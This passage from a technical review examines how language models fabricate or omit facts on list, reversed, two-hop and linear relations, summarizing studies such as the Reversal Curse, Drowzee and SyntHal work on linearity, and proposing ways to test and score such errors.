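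Bui and colleagues put a similar check inside the prompt. Their model first checked whether the person was alive or the company privately owned, and returned a blank if so. When they removed this step, F1 on the validation set fell from 0.50 to 0.36 for city of death and from 0.76 to 0.57 for stock exchanges. They attribute the drop to the model inventing answers to questions that had none.

Khalil and Mourad also found that the ordinary chat version of their model did worse on every relation than the base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The chat version scored 0.568 overall. The size of the drop varied between models. With everything else held constant, using the chat version's weights lowered the score by 0.085 for two Gemma 3 models but did not lower it for Gemma 2 27B.

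### Omissions and fabrications in long lists

A list can leave out true members or include false ones, and F1 combines both kinds of error into one score. Suppose an award has 200 winners. One system lists 20 names, all correct, and another lists 200 names, 36 of them correct.

| | Names listed | Correct | False | Omitted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 20 | 20 | 0 | 180 | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |
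| Long list | 200 | 36 | 164 | 164 | 18% | 18% | 0.18 |

The scores are equal, but only the second system produced false names. A measure of fabrication therefore has to use precision or a count of false names.

The best 2025 result on award winners had an F1 of 0.18, with a precision of 0.16 and a recall of 0.21. On an average question, about five in six of the listed names were wrong, and about four in five of the true winners were missing. Creo and colleagues had the same precision but a recall of only 0.04, so their lists left out far more winners. All of these figures are rough because the test included only ten awards.

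F1 can also favor padding a list. Suppose a system adds one more name that has a probability p of being right. The bottom of the F1 fraction grows by 1, and the top grows by 2p on average. Adding the name therefore raises the expected score whenever:

p > F1 ÷ 2

When F1 is 0.18, a name with a 10% chance of being right is worth adding. This helps to explain why ReWiSe's threshold for awards is only 5%. With 20 replies, 5% is one reply, so ReWiSe keeps every name that the model produces even once, and its precision was 0.05.

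The scoring has the opposite effect on the city-of-death relation. A blank scores better when the chance that there is no answer exceeds the chance that the model's best guess is right. More than half the stored answers are blank, so systems tuned for a high score return few answers. A team that tunes its thresholds to F1 will therefore discourage fabrication on one relation and encourage it on another, and differences in fabrication rates between the two relations will partly reflect that tuning.

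Khalil and Mourad tried to separate real winners from invented ones by asking the model about each doubtful name. For each name that appeared in at least 2 of 64 replies, they asked eight times whether the person had won the award, and kept the name if at least 75% of the answers were "yes". On validation questions, a real winner scored higher than a false one 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The check raised F1 for awards by 0.027. Their final lists had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.34.

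A name scored as wrong isn't necessarily a fabrication. "Robert Caro" and "Robert A. Caro" refer to the same person, but without a cleanup step the scoring would count the second as an error. The official definition treats an award and its predecessor as separate, so a Medal of Freedom winner would count as an error on a list of Presidential Medal of Freedom recipients. That looks more like a recall error than a fabrication. Checking a sample of the names scored as wrong by hand would show how many belong to people with no connection to the award.

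### How a model chooses the next item

To list several answers, a model has to recall them without repeating any. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studied how Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B do this when asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor.

Both models process text in a stack of 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. *Attention* copies information from one position in the text to another, and an *MLP*, a small neural network, transforms the information at each position. By translating the output of each part into scores for possible next words, Yan and Jia found this sequence:

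1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject, such as "China", to the last position in the text, where the model will produce its next word.
2. The MLPs use that information to raise the scores of all the answers, including any the model has already given. Earlier answers also help to raise the scores of new ones.
3. From about layer 28, attention to the earlier answers lowers their scores, and the MLPs lower them further.
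4. In the last layers, the scores of the answers rise again, and the next answer ends up with the highest score.

The model repeats the whole process for each item. If it has already listed Beijing, it first raises the scores of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou together, then lowers Beijing's score so that Shanghai scores highest.

Yan and Jia confirmed that the model relies on both the subject and the earlier answers. They added noise to one or the other, then restored parts of the model's normal activity. Restoring activity at the most important points changed the probability of the next answer by about 55 percentage points.

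The models gave three correct answers much more often for cities than for songs or films:

| Question | Subjects | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cities in a country | 168 | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Three songs by an artist | 2,077 | 12.6% | 9.9% |
| Three films with an actor | 8,790 | 14.6% | 11.0% |

A list counted as correct only if all three answers were right. A model that got each song right half the time, independently of the others, would score about 12.5%, so these figures don't mean most of the songs were invented. Exact matching also rejected some valid answers, such as "Mission: Impossible" when the stored title was "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Yan and Jia suggest that obscure subjects and outdated data also lowered the scores.

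The mechanism could explain why models pad lists with false members. Suppose a model has to name three countries that border the United States, and its internal scores are 9 for Canada, 8 for Mexico and 4 for Guatemala. After it lists Canada and Mexico, suppression pushes their scores far down, which leaves Guatemala with the highest score of any country. The model still stops at two if the score for ending the list is 5, but it adds Guatemala if the request for three countries lowers that score to 3.

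This explanation is untested. Yan and Jia excluded subjects with fewer than three stored answers and analyzed only lists in which all three answers were right. Their models always had another true answer to give, so the study shows how a model moves from one true answer to the next, but not what it does when no true answers remain. A direct test would be to ask a model for three neighbors of countries that have only two, and compare the score for ending the list with the score of the highest-scoring false answer.

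Omissions have a better-supported explanation. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the members of 37 well-known sets, such as the German states and the Formula One world champions. The models tended to list each set in its usual order, alphabetical for the states and chronological for the champions. The researchers divide the process into retrieving the members, sorting them and selecting the next one.

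The lists got worse when the researchers disturbed that order by writing the start of the model's answer themselves and letting the model continue. The table shows the average F1, in percent, for Gemma 3 12B.

| Start of the list | Fewer than 15 members | 15 to 50 members | More than 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5 | 89.7 | 80.9 |
| The usual first member | 92.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| One random member | 90.1 | 83.3 | 72.8 |
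| Several members, shuffled | 84.7 | 73.9 | 48.2 |

The model's knowledge was the same in every row, so a poor list does not prove that the model lacks the missing facts. Schrader and colleagues also examined three missing racing champions. All three ranked high among the candidates early in the list, but none ever ranked first, so the model never named them. This kind of omission is the opposite of fabrication, because the model fails to state something it has learned.

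### Practical checks

Anyone testing a model on relations like these can separate the different errors with a few extra questions.

The first question should establish whether an answer exists. Before asking where someone died, for example, a test can ask whether the person has died as of a stated date. The wording should suit the relation, so a question about a company's stock exchange would follow one about whether its shares trade publicly. The 2026 results support this check, but it can also make a model withhold answers it has. A fair test therefore includes both people known to have died and people known to be alive, and reports the errors for each group separately.

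One check is to ask the model how many answers there are, in a separate conversation, before asking for the names. If the first reply gives a country two neighbors and the second lists four, at least one of the replies is wrong. The request for names should not specify a number, because asking for ten makes the model more likely to supply ten. The model can also invent the count, so a total from an outside source is better where one exists. None of the competition entries tested this check on its own.

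**Measuring precision by position in the list can reveal a decline that the overall figure doesn't show.** Suppose a tester collects 50 lists of 30 award winners and finds that 90% of the names in the first ten places are right, 70% in the next ten and 30% in the last ten. Overall precision is 63%. Cutting each list after 20 names would raise it to 80% but remove an average of three true names per list.

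A comparison of accuracy across list positions should use only lists of at least 30 names, because otherwise the later positions would cover only the awards that produced long lists. Even then, a decline could have more than one cause. Models may name famous winners first, so later names may be wrong because the remaining winners are obscure. Sets of known size allow a clearer test. If an award has 12 winners and the model lists 15 different people, at least three of the names must be wrong.

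## Checking symmetric, inverse and composed relations

A model can also fail to state a fact it has learned because the question starts from the other end of the triple. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. After training on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", a model may be unable to answer "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" The model assigns the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

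*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) used invented celebrities in its main experiment, so the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. Some training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". Each description fits only one person, so a question in either direction has one right answer.

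Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly, but only 33% of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" This comparison is less controlled because the second question starts from a much less famous person, and a parent can have several children. The figures also count only correct answers, so they don't show whether GPT-4 fabricated names. Its responses to the other 67% of the parent-to-child questions could be refusals, false names or a mixture.

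The usual explanation is that a language model learns to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. The sentence about Daphne Barrington therefore trains a model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film.

Training on a very large amount of text does not solve the problem, because most names and facts are rare and may appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each passage forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. The backward version of the second example would begin "Uriah Hawthorne called is 'Abyssal Melodies' of composer". This greatly improved performance on reversed questions, but that alone doesn't show whether the remaining failures were refusals or false names.

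### Failed reversals and false reversals

Suppose a model has learned that Marie Curie was married to Pierre, but replies "I don't know" when asked for the name of Pierre's wife. It has failed to use the symmetry of marriage, but it has said nothing false. If it has learned that Marie was the mother of Irène and answers "Irène" when asked for the name of Marie's mother, the reversal produces a false statement, because "mother of" is antisymmetric.

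A model that fails to reverse a relation can still make a false statement by naming some other woman as Pierre's wife. That error is closer to misremembering than to fabrication, because the training text supported the right answer. But a model that cannot use that support is in much the same position as with an unfamiliar subject, and it should decline to answer.

Most research on the reversal curse measures how often models correctly answer valid reversed questions, so it provides little evidence about false reversals.

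### Word order or the meaning of the relation

A model might fail to reverse a fact because it has not learned that "father" and "son" are inverses, or because it can recall names only in the order they appeared in its training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) separated these explanations by training small models from scratch on artificial families.

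Their training text included many families with each relation stated in both directions, which could teach the models that "father" and "son" go together. For 500 other sets of facts, the text gave only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". The researchers could then ask two kinds of question:

- "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to switch from "father" to "son", but the names stay in the trained order, A then B.
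- "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the text, but the model has to produce A after reading B.

Under suitable training conditions, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions that required an inference, but at best about 50% of questions whose answers the text had stated outright.

Symmetric relations such as "friend" gave similar results, although they don't require learning a second word. When the text stated people's jobs in both orders, the gap between the two directions almost disappeared. Word order therefore explains most of the failure in these models.

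Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the models could apply the rules to new people when the prompt supplied the facts. They gave the older model GPT-2 extra training on the artificial families, then asked it to complete texts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Without the extra training, it was right 6% of the time on inverse relations and 8% on symmetric ones. Accuracy on both rose to about 38% with 30,000 training samples and about 99% with 50,000.

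The prompt contains only two names, so a model could succeed by repeating whichever name it did not read last. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts are possible. A model using this shortcut would also falsely complete "A is the father of B. B is the father of" with A. The study did not test antisymmetry, so it cannot rule out this shortcut.

The artificial families were also simpler than real ones. They paired "father" with "son" and treated "brother" as symmetric, but a real father may have a daughter, and a real brother may have a sister. A model that applied the artificial rules everywhere would pass the test but make false statements about real people, such as that Irène Curie was the son of Pierre.

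The study measured accuracy, and its question-and-answer training contained no examples of declining to answer. Its error rate therefore does not measure how often a model would fabricate an answer if it could abstain.

### Training on statements that add no information

Ma, Huang and colleagues reported in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (February 2026) that models can learn to reverse facts without being trained on any reversed ones. They also trained the models on statements that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge.

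A simplified example with one couple shows why this could work. Suppose a model stores the strength of each association in a small table.

| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 | *x* |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

Alice's husband is Bob, so the bottom-left cell is 1. Alice's name is Alice and Bob's name is Bob, so both diagonal cells are 1. The remaining value, *x*, is the association needed to answer "Who is Bob's wife?"

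Training in Ma and colleagues' simplified model favors tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be lower when the rows and columns follow a common pattern. For a table with two rows and two columns, it equals:

√(sum of the squared entries + 2 × |determinant|)

The determinant is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. The norm is √(3 + 2) ≈ 2.24 if *x* is 0 and √(4 + 0) = 2 if *x* is 1, so training favors the reversed association. Without the identity statements, the diagonal entries would be 0. The norm would then be 1 for *x* = 0 and 2 for *x* = 1, so training would not favor the reversal.

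Ma and colleagues proved a fuller version of this result for a one-layer model with fixed attention. They also tested it on Llama 3.2 1B, using 100 random pairs of names for "husband and wife" and another 100 for "parent and child". Accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to nearly 50% for both relations.

Adding the statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help the larger model, but adding "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" did, especially when the researchers repeated the original fact six times.

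Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from near 100% when each name was a number that the model processed as one piece of text to about 50% for two-piece names and 10% for three-piece names. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) similarly found that ordinary models learned to reverse one-to-one relations when each entity had its own symbol instead of a name, with mean reciprocal ranks between 0.81 and 0.98. They argue that models have difficulty connecting a name they read with the same name as a possible answer, and that learning about one name interferes with others that share parts of it. Their models ranked candidates and could not decline to answer.

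Ma and colleagues measured one kind of false answer directly. Early in training, the model almost always completed "The wife of Bob is" with "Bob", a shortcut it could copy from the extra statements. The rate of this error fell to about 10% within 200 steps and then slowly rose, reaching about 60% with the less effective wording. These results show that a model can learn a false pattern faster than a valid reversal. Because the test did not offer or count abstention, they do not show how often the model would choose the false answer over "I don't know".

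### One stored fact or two

Another way to improve reversal is to train a model to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry questioned whether this training makes a model treat the two directions as one fact.

The first method used BERT-style models, which filled in blanks using text from both sides. The second used models that read from left to right, which saw a sentence with a blank and then learned to produce the complete sentence. The training data included most facts in both directions, to teach the models that the relation was reversible, but included the test facts in only one direction. The table shows the percentage of reversed questions answered correctly.

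| Test | BERT-style training | Left-to-right training with blanks | Either method, never blanking out the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Ordinary left-to-right training scored close to zero. The last column shows that the models could reverse a fact only if they had been trained to predict its subject, so the method seems to work by training them in the missing direction. The two methods were tested with different models on the word and celebrity tests, so the gaps between the first two columns may not come from the methods alone.

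Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for 20 facts. The activity for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In the left-to-right model, a simple classifier could not distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. The researchers conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, although their classifier could detect only linear patterns.

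Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, reached a more favorable conclusion about masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order. In a simplified one-layer version, the support that a word B gives to the answer A is:

attention to B × stored link from B to A

The position of the words changes the model's attention but not the stored link. Training on "[blank] is B" strengthens this link, which the model can also use to complete "B is [blank]". Both directions therefore share part of what the model has learned.

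These findings are compatible. Jeon and colleagues analyzed stored weights, mainly in a one-layer model, while Coda-Forno and colleagues measured activity in deeper models of other kinds. In both studies, training included predicting A from B. Neither study shows that a model can reverse a fact without such training.

If a model stores the two directions separately, it may correctly name a film that Daphne Barrington directed but have no usable answer when asked who directed that film. A correct answer in one direction would then be a poor reason to trust the model's answer in the other, which matters for deciding when it should abstain. Both studies measured how well the models predicted the right answer, not whether they declined to answer, so they do not show fabrication.

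Both also concern valid reversals. Coda-Forno and colleagues taught their models that the relations were reversible, and Jeon and colleagues limited their analysis to questions whose answers follow from the learned fact. A useful test would mix "married to" with "mother of" and count how often better reversal on the first is accompanied by false reversals on the second.

### When a direction effect is a cardinality effect

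Reversing a question about a person's birthplace also changes its cardinality, from one right answer to many. A drop in accuracy on the reversed question could therefore come from its direction, its cardinality or both. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the reversal curse for any set of pairs linked by a relation, which includes questions with one right answer and questions with many.

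The choice of answer key can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a model has read that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and it answers "Who was born in Warsaw?" with "Alfred Tarski". The answer is true, but it does not show that the model reversed the fact about Curie. A key that accepts only Curie would count this true answer as wrong, while a key that accepts anyone born in Warsaw would count it as a successful reversal.

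Fabrication is also harder to detect in this direction. If a model is asked who was born in Warsaw and makes up a common Polish name, somebody with that name probably was born there. A made-up birthplace for a known person is much easier to check.

A researcher could separate the two effects by training a model on invented facts in one order and comparing a one-to-one relation with a many-to-one relation.

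| Relation | Question in the trained order | Reversed question | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of (one-to-one) | 90% correct | 60% correct | 30 points |
| Place of birth (many-to-one) | 90% correct | 30% correct | 60 points |

In this made-up result, direction explains a drop of 30 points. The extra 30 points for place of birth could come from cardinality, if the names and sentences are otherwise similar. Another option is to add a detail that leaves only one right answer, such as "Which winner of two Nobel Prizes was born in Warsaw?" The model may then answer from the added detail instead of the birthplace, so this works best with invented people whose other details appear nowhere else.

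### Two-hop questions

A composed relation joins two facts. To answer "In which city was Irène Joliot-Curie's mother born?", a model must identify Marie Curie and then recall that she was born in Warsaw. Researchers call this latent two-hop recall when the model does not write down the intermediate name.

A model may know both facts needed to answer a two-hop question and still fail to combine them. According to Ma and colleagues, an earlier team used identity statements in 2025 to help models trained only on single facts answer such questions.

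Composition also seems harder to learn than reversal. Zhu and colleagues tested the rule that if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. Accuracy was near zero with 50,000 training samples. With 100,000, it rose to 47.6%, compared with about 95% for symmetric and inverse relations. The test did not count abstentions, and because the prompt supplied both facts, it measured whether models could apply the rule rather than recall the facts.

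Shortcuts can produce plausible but wrong answers. A model might say that Irène's mother was born in Paris because Irène herself was born there. A reader could easily accept this answer because the family has a real connection to the city.

Shortcuts can also produce right answers. The answer to "What is the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born?" is Berlin, where Einstein also lived. A model could answer correctly from that association without identifying Germany. Good test questions therefore avoid final answers that often appear alongside the starting subject.

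Testing for fabrication also requires knowing which of the two facts behind a two-hop question the model has. For example, before asking a model 200 two-hop questions, a tester could ask about each fact separately.

| | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows both facts | 120 | 84 | 24 | 12 |
| Model lacks at least one fact | 80 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

The model combined facts correctly in 70% of the first row's questions. In the second row, it should usually have abstained, but it gave a specific answer to 50 of the 80 questions (62.5%). The 10 right answers in that row are probably guesses or shortcuts. Combining the two rows would give an accuracy of 47%, which would hide both results.

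As with single facts, a guess should be harder to detect when the final answer is a country than when it is a doctoral supervisor. The studies of reversal and composition described so far have not tested this prediction.

### Patterns that usually hold

Some composed relations are only tendencies, such as the link between birthplace and nationality. Ma and colleagues describe how a model could learn such a pattern from text saying that Jone lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan. The model may infer that Mike speaks Japanese. This inference is valid in their formal version, where people who share the first fact always share the second, but some real residents of Japan do not speak Japanese.

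They also proved that, in their simplified model, reversing a fact using identity statements is equivalent to this kind of inference. The same learning process could therefore produce both valid reversals and unsupported guesses. Training that improves reversal might also make a model extend tendencies too far, but they did not test this.

A hedged reply such as "Mike probably speaks Japanese" would avoid the error, but a test that accepts only one-word answers doesn't allow it.

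### How Drowzee derives questions from rules

In *Drowzee*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built a program that uses five logical rules to turn known facts into new questions. It started with about 1.6 million triples from Wikidata and Wikipedia.

| Rule | Known facts | Derived conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize | "Marie Curie did not win a Nobel Prize" is false |
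| Symmetry | Marie was married to Pierre | Pierre was married to Marie |
| Inversion | Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami | Murakami was influenced by Brautigan |
| Transitivity | Ulm is in Baden-Württemberg, which is in Germany | Ulm is in Germany |
| Composition | Two people served in the First World War | They took part in the same war |

The program produced 7,200 yes-or-no questions in nine fields. Li and colleagues asked six models to answer each one and list the facts behind their answer. The models could also reply "I don't know", which counted as a normal response. The share of faulty responses ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for the worst model. All six models are now old, so the method is more useful today than these rates.

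Transitive questions produced the most errors. Composite questions came second and were especially difficult in the fields of people and history. Li and colleagues report which rule produced the most errors for each model and field, but not the average error rate for every rule. Questions built from several facts give a model more chances to get one wrong, so the ranking may partly reflect the number of facts involved.

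They did not test symmetry separately, because swapping the two entities adds no new knowledge. A separate test would still be useful because a model can get a fact right in one direction and wrong in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse.

To separate faulty knowledge from faulty inference, Drowzee extracts triples from the model's explanation and compares them with the correct ones:

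similarity = items in both sets ÷ different items in either set

It calculates this similarity separately for the entities and the relations. It labels the response faulty knowledge if the entity similarity is below 0.8, and faulty inference if the relation similarity is below 0.8. A response can receive both labels.

Llama 2 7B correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. Both served in the First World War. But the model's explanation said that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and fought in the Chechen wars. A test that checked only the final answer would have missed these errors.

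The labels are rough, however. Suppose the correct explanation names three entities, and a model names the same three plus one true but unnecessary detail. The similarity is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, so Drowzee would label the response faulty knowledge. Drowzee would label a response faulty inference if the model connected the right people with the wrong relation, even if it did so because it had learned a false fact.

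Li and colleagues attribute about half of the errors to inference and about 40% to knowledge. They used GPT-4 to help sort the errors, and a manual check of 100 cases found that GPT-4 was right about 71% of the time. At that accuracy, the difference between the two shares is too small to show which cause is more common.

Drowzee comes closer to measuring fabrication than the reversal studies do because the models could decline to answer. But every question had a right answer, so it did not test cases where declining was the only right reply. It also gave the same credit for declining whether or not the model knew the answer.

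### Newer tests based on logic

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) extended Drowzee to questions about time. Error rates on these questions ranged from 16.7% to 39.2% across nine models.

One question was whether the television series *Ben 10* aired between one and three years after 2000. Claude 3.5 gave the right dates, 2005 to 2008, but wrongly inferred that they fell between 2001 and 2003. The question was yes-or-no, so we can't tell from this error whether the model would have abstained if given the option.

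In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested consistency without an answer key. They gave a model some statements and asked whether a conclusion followed, then asked again after rewriting the problem in a logically equivalent form. If the answer changed, at least one of the two answers was wrong.

They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 3,091 such pairs. The answers changed in 20.8% to 29.4% of pairs, depending on the model. Replacing a problem's names or properties changed 33% of answers on average, compared with 16% for changes such as reordering or repeating statements. This suggests that the models relied partly on familiar words rather than logical form.

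Consistent answers can still be wrong. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both answers were right in 61.0% of pairs, and the answers differed in 20.8%. In the other 18.2%, the answers agreed but were wrong, so a consistency check alone would have missed these errors.

The models could answer "Unknown", which in this test meant that the statements neither proved nor disproved the conclusion, not that the model lacked knowledge. The test therefore measured reasoning from given facts rather than fabrication.

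### A consistency check

A practitioner can combine these ideas by asking related questions about facts that a model reliably gets right. Each question should go in a separate conversation, so that one answer does not supply the next. The instructions should permit "I don't know" and "the information doesn't settle this" as answers.

The following set covers the main patterns. Tavin Oresk is an invented person.

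| What it checks | Question | Acceptable reply | Reply that reveals a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting fact | Who was Irène Joliot-Curie's mother? | Marie Curie | Any other name |
| Valid inversion | Name a daughter of Marie Curie. | Irène or Ève | Any other name |
| Symmetry | Who was Pierre Curie's wife? | Marie Curie | Any other name |
| False reversal | Who was Marie Curie's mother? | Bronisława Skłodowska, or "I don't know" | Irène |
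| Two hops | In which city was Irène Joliot-Curie's mother born? | Warsaw | Paris |
| A tendency | Tavin Oresk was born in Lisbon. What is his nationality? | His birthplace does not settle it | "Portuguese", stated as a fact |
| Invented subject | Who was Tavin Oresk's wife? | "I don't know" | Any name |

The Curies are so famous that a model has probably read most of these facts in both directions. This family illustrates the questions, but a real test needs less familiar families and at least about 100 sets. It should also ask symmetric questions in both directions and word each question in more than one way.

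The scoring should again keep refusals separate from false answers. For example, a model asked to reverse 100 facts it knows might answer 60 correctly, decline 30 and give a false name for 10. Its accuracy would be 60%, but only 10% of its replies would be false.

Questions that can prompt a false reversal need a different measure, the share of answers that reverse the relation. If a model answers 100 questions like "Who was Marie Curie's mother?" and names the daughter instead in 8 of them, its false-reversal rate is 8%. Other wrong names should be counted separately because they may be ordinary guesses.

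When two replies contradict each other, the tester should look up both facts before deciding which reply is wrong. When they agree, the tester should still check at least a sample, because fabricated replies can be consistent. For example, a model might give the fabricated answer "Mara Oresk" when asked for Tavin Oresk's wife, and later give "Tavin Oresk" when asked for Mara Oresk's husband.

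## Using relational linearity to predict fabrication

Relational linearity describes how a particular model represents facts, so it can vary between models, unlike cardinality and logical patterns, which describe the facts themselves. A relation is highly linear if a single formula can closely approximate the model's internal representation of the object from its representation of any subject. Lu and colleagues found that models fabricated more often on relations with higher linearity.

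They suggest that such a formula also works on subjects the model has learned nothing about. A formula that maps Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar will also map an invented name to some instrument, because it gives an output for any input. If no single formula fits a relation, as with chief executives, the model has to rely on what it learned about each company. It may then have no answer for an invented company, which would make a refusal more likely.

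### Replacing part of a model with one formula

Each layer of a language model computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each piece of text. By the middle layers, the hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis" contains information about him, including his instrument. After the words "Miles Davis plays the", the hidden state in the last layer determines the next word, "trumpet". The layers in between perform a long and highly non-linear computation.

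Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one affine map could replace that computation:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's hidden state and o is the hidden state at the last layer. W is a matrix, b is an offset, and β is a number that corrects for W making changes too small. The map is called a linear relational embedding, after a method that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2000.

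To find W, Hernandez and colleagues measured how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. They averaged the results over eight examples of a relation, so W and b are the same for every subject.

They then compared the map with the full model on new subjects. *Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which both produce the same next piece of text. The main model was GPT-J, and the test covered 47 relations. The map matched the model for more than half of the subjects on 48% of these relations. For companies' chief executives, no linear method they tried matched GPT-J more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly. The least linear relations tended to have names of people or companies as answers.

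Models newer than GPT-J show similar differences. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports faithfulness of 87.5% for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers in OLMo 3 7B.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the map in reverse to change a model's answers. To make GPT-J give Miles Davis a guitar, they took o′, the last-layer state for Cat Stevens, and added this to the hidden state for Miles Davis:

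Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Across relations, the success rate of such edits correlated with faithfulness at 0.84. Therefore, for linear relations, the map captures something that affects the model's answers about real subjects. The experiment included no invented subjects and did not count refusals.

### How to score a relation's linearity

Lu and colleagues used the same collection of facts but fitted the map differently. They gave each model a question followed by its stored answer. They averaged the hidden states over the subject's name in a middle layer to get s, and over the answer in a late layer to get o. For each relation, they used three quarters of the triples to find the W and b that minimize:

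Σ‖oᵢ − (Wsᵢ + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first part adds up the squared errors. The second part, with λ set to 1, penalizes large entries in W. Without this penalty, many maps would fit the training triples perfectly, because each hidden state contains more numbers than the relation has triples. Statisticians call this method ridge regression.

The remaining quarter of the triples supplies the score. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

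Δcos = average of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

For example, suppose the subject is at (1, 0) and the object at (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If the map predicts (0.6, 0.8), the prediction's similarity to the object is 0.8, and this triple contributes 0.8 to the average. Lu and colleagues report scores of 0.62 for a company's chief executive, 0.69 for a person's father, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.94 for a landmark's country. Across 28 relations, the correlation between the score and faithfulness was 0.86 to 0.90.

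If W is fixed as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, only a translation remains:

predicted object = s + d

The vector d is the average difference between the object's and subject's hidden states. Adding d to the subject is the same step as in TransE, except that TransE learns its entity vectors to fit this step, whereas the language model's hidden states already exist. The translation-only score predicted fabrication about as well as the full score, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.81.

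That is surprising, because Hernandez and colleagues found that a translation reproduced GPT-J's answers much less faithfully than the full map. A coarser property, such as how similar a relation's answers are to each other, may therefore be enough to predict fabrication, without a map that finds the right answer for each subject.

A map can get a high Δcos while ignoring the subject. For example, if every country's vector had a similarity of 0.9 to the average country and 0.1 to the landmarks, a map that returned the average country for every landmark would score about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A stricter measure would subtract this constant map's score.

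Lu and colleagues ran a comparable check on faithfulness. Always giving a relation's most common answer matched the models' answers about 20% of the time, compared with 53% to 56% for the fitted maps, so the maps do more than repeat a default answer. Faithfulness also predicted fabrication, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.83, but it too is easier to achieve on relations with a dominant answer.

The choice of layer and wording can also affect the score. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* uses a different test to study how linearity varies across layers and paraphrased questions. Lu and colleagues kept the layers fixed but recomputed their score with three prompt formats, using both a full map and a translation for each. The correlation with fabrication remained positive in every case.

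### Results on invented subjects

Lu and colleagues' test set, SyntHal, contains questions on 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations. The table shows each model's average fabrication rate and the correlation between a relation's linearity and its fabrication rate.

| Model | Fabrication rate | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 0.19 to 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
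| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.84 |

Qwen fabricated four times as often as Llama, but linearity predicted the differences between relations about equally well in both.

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which draws 15 relations at random from the original 15, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Gemma's interval is so wide that the true correlation could be weak or nearly perfect. Leaving out one relation, a superhero's archenemy, raises Gemma's correlation considerably, to 0.80. In all four models, the correlation stayed positive whichever relation Lu and colleagues left out.

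Every model answered the same questions, so if the 15 relations are unusual, all four results will be misleading in the same way. An earlier version of the study, by Lu, Liu and Schütze (2026), covered six relations and reported correlations of 0.78 to 0.82. Three of the four correlations on 15 relations are below that range.

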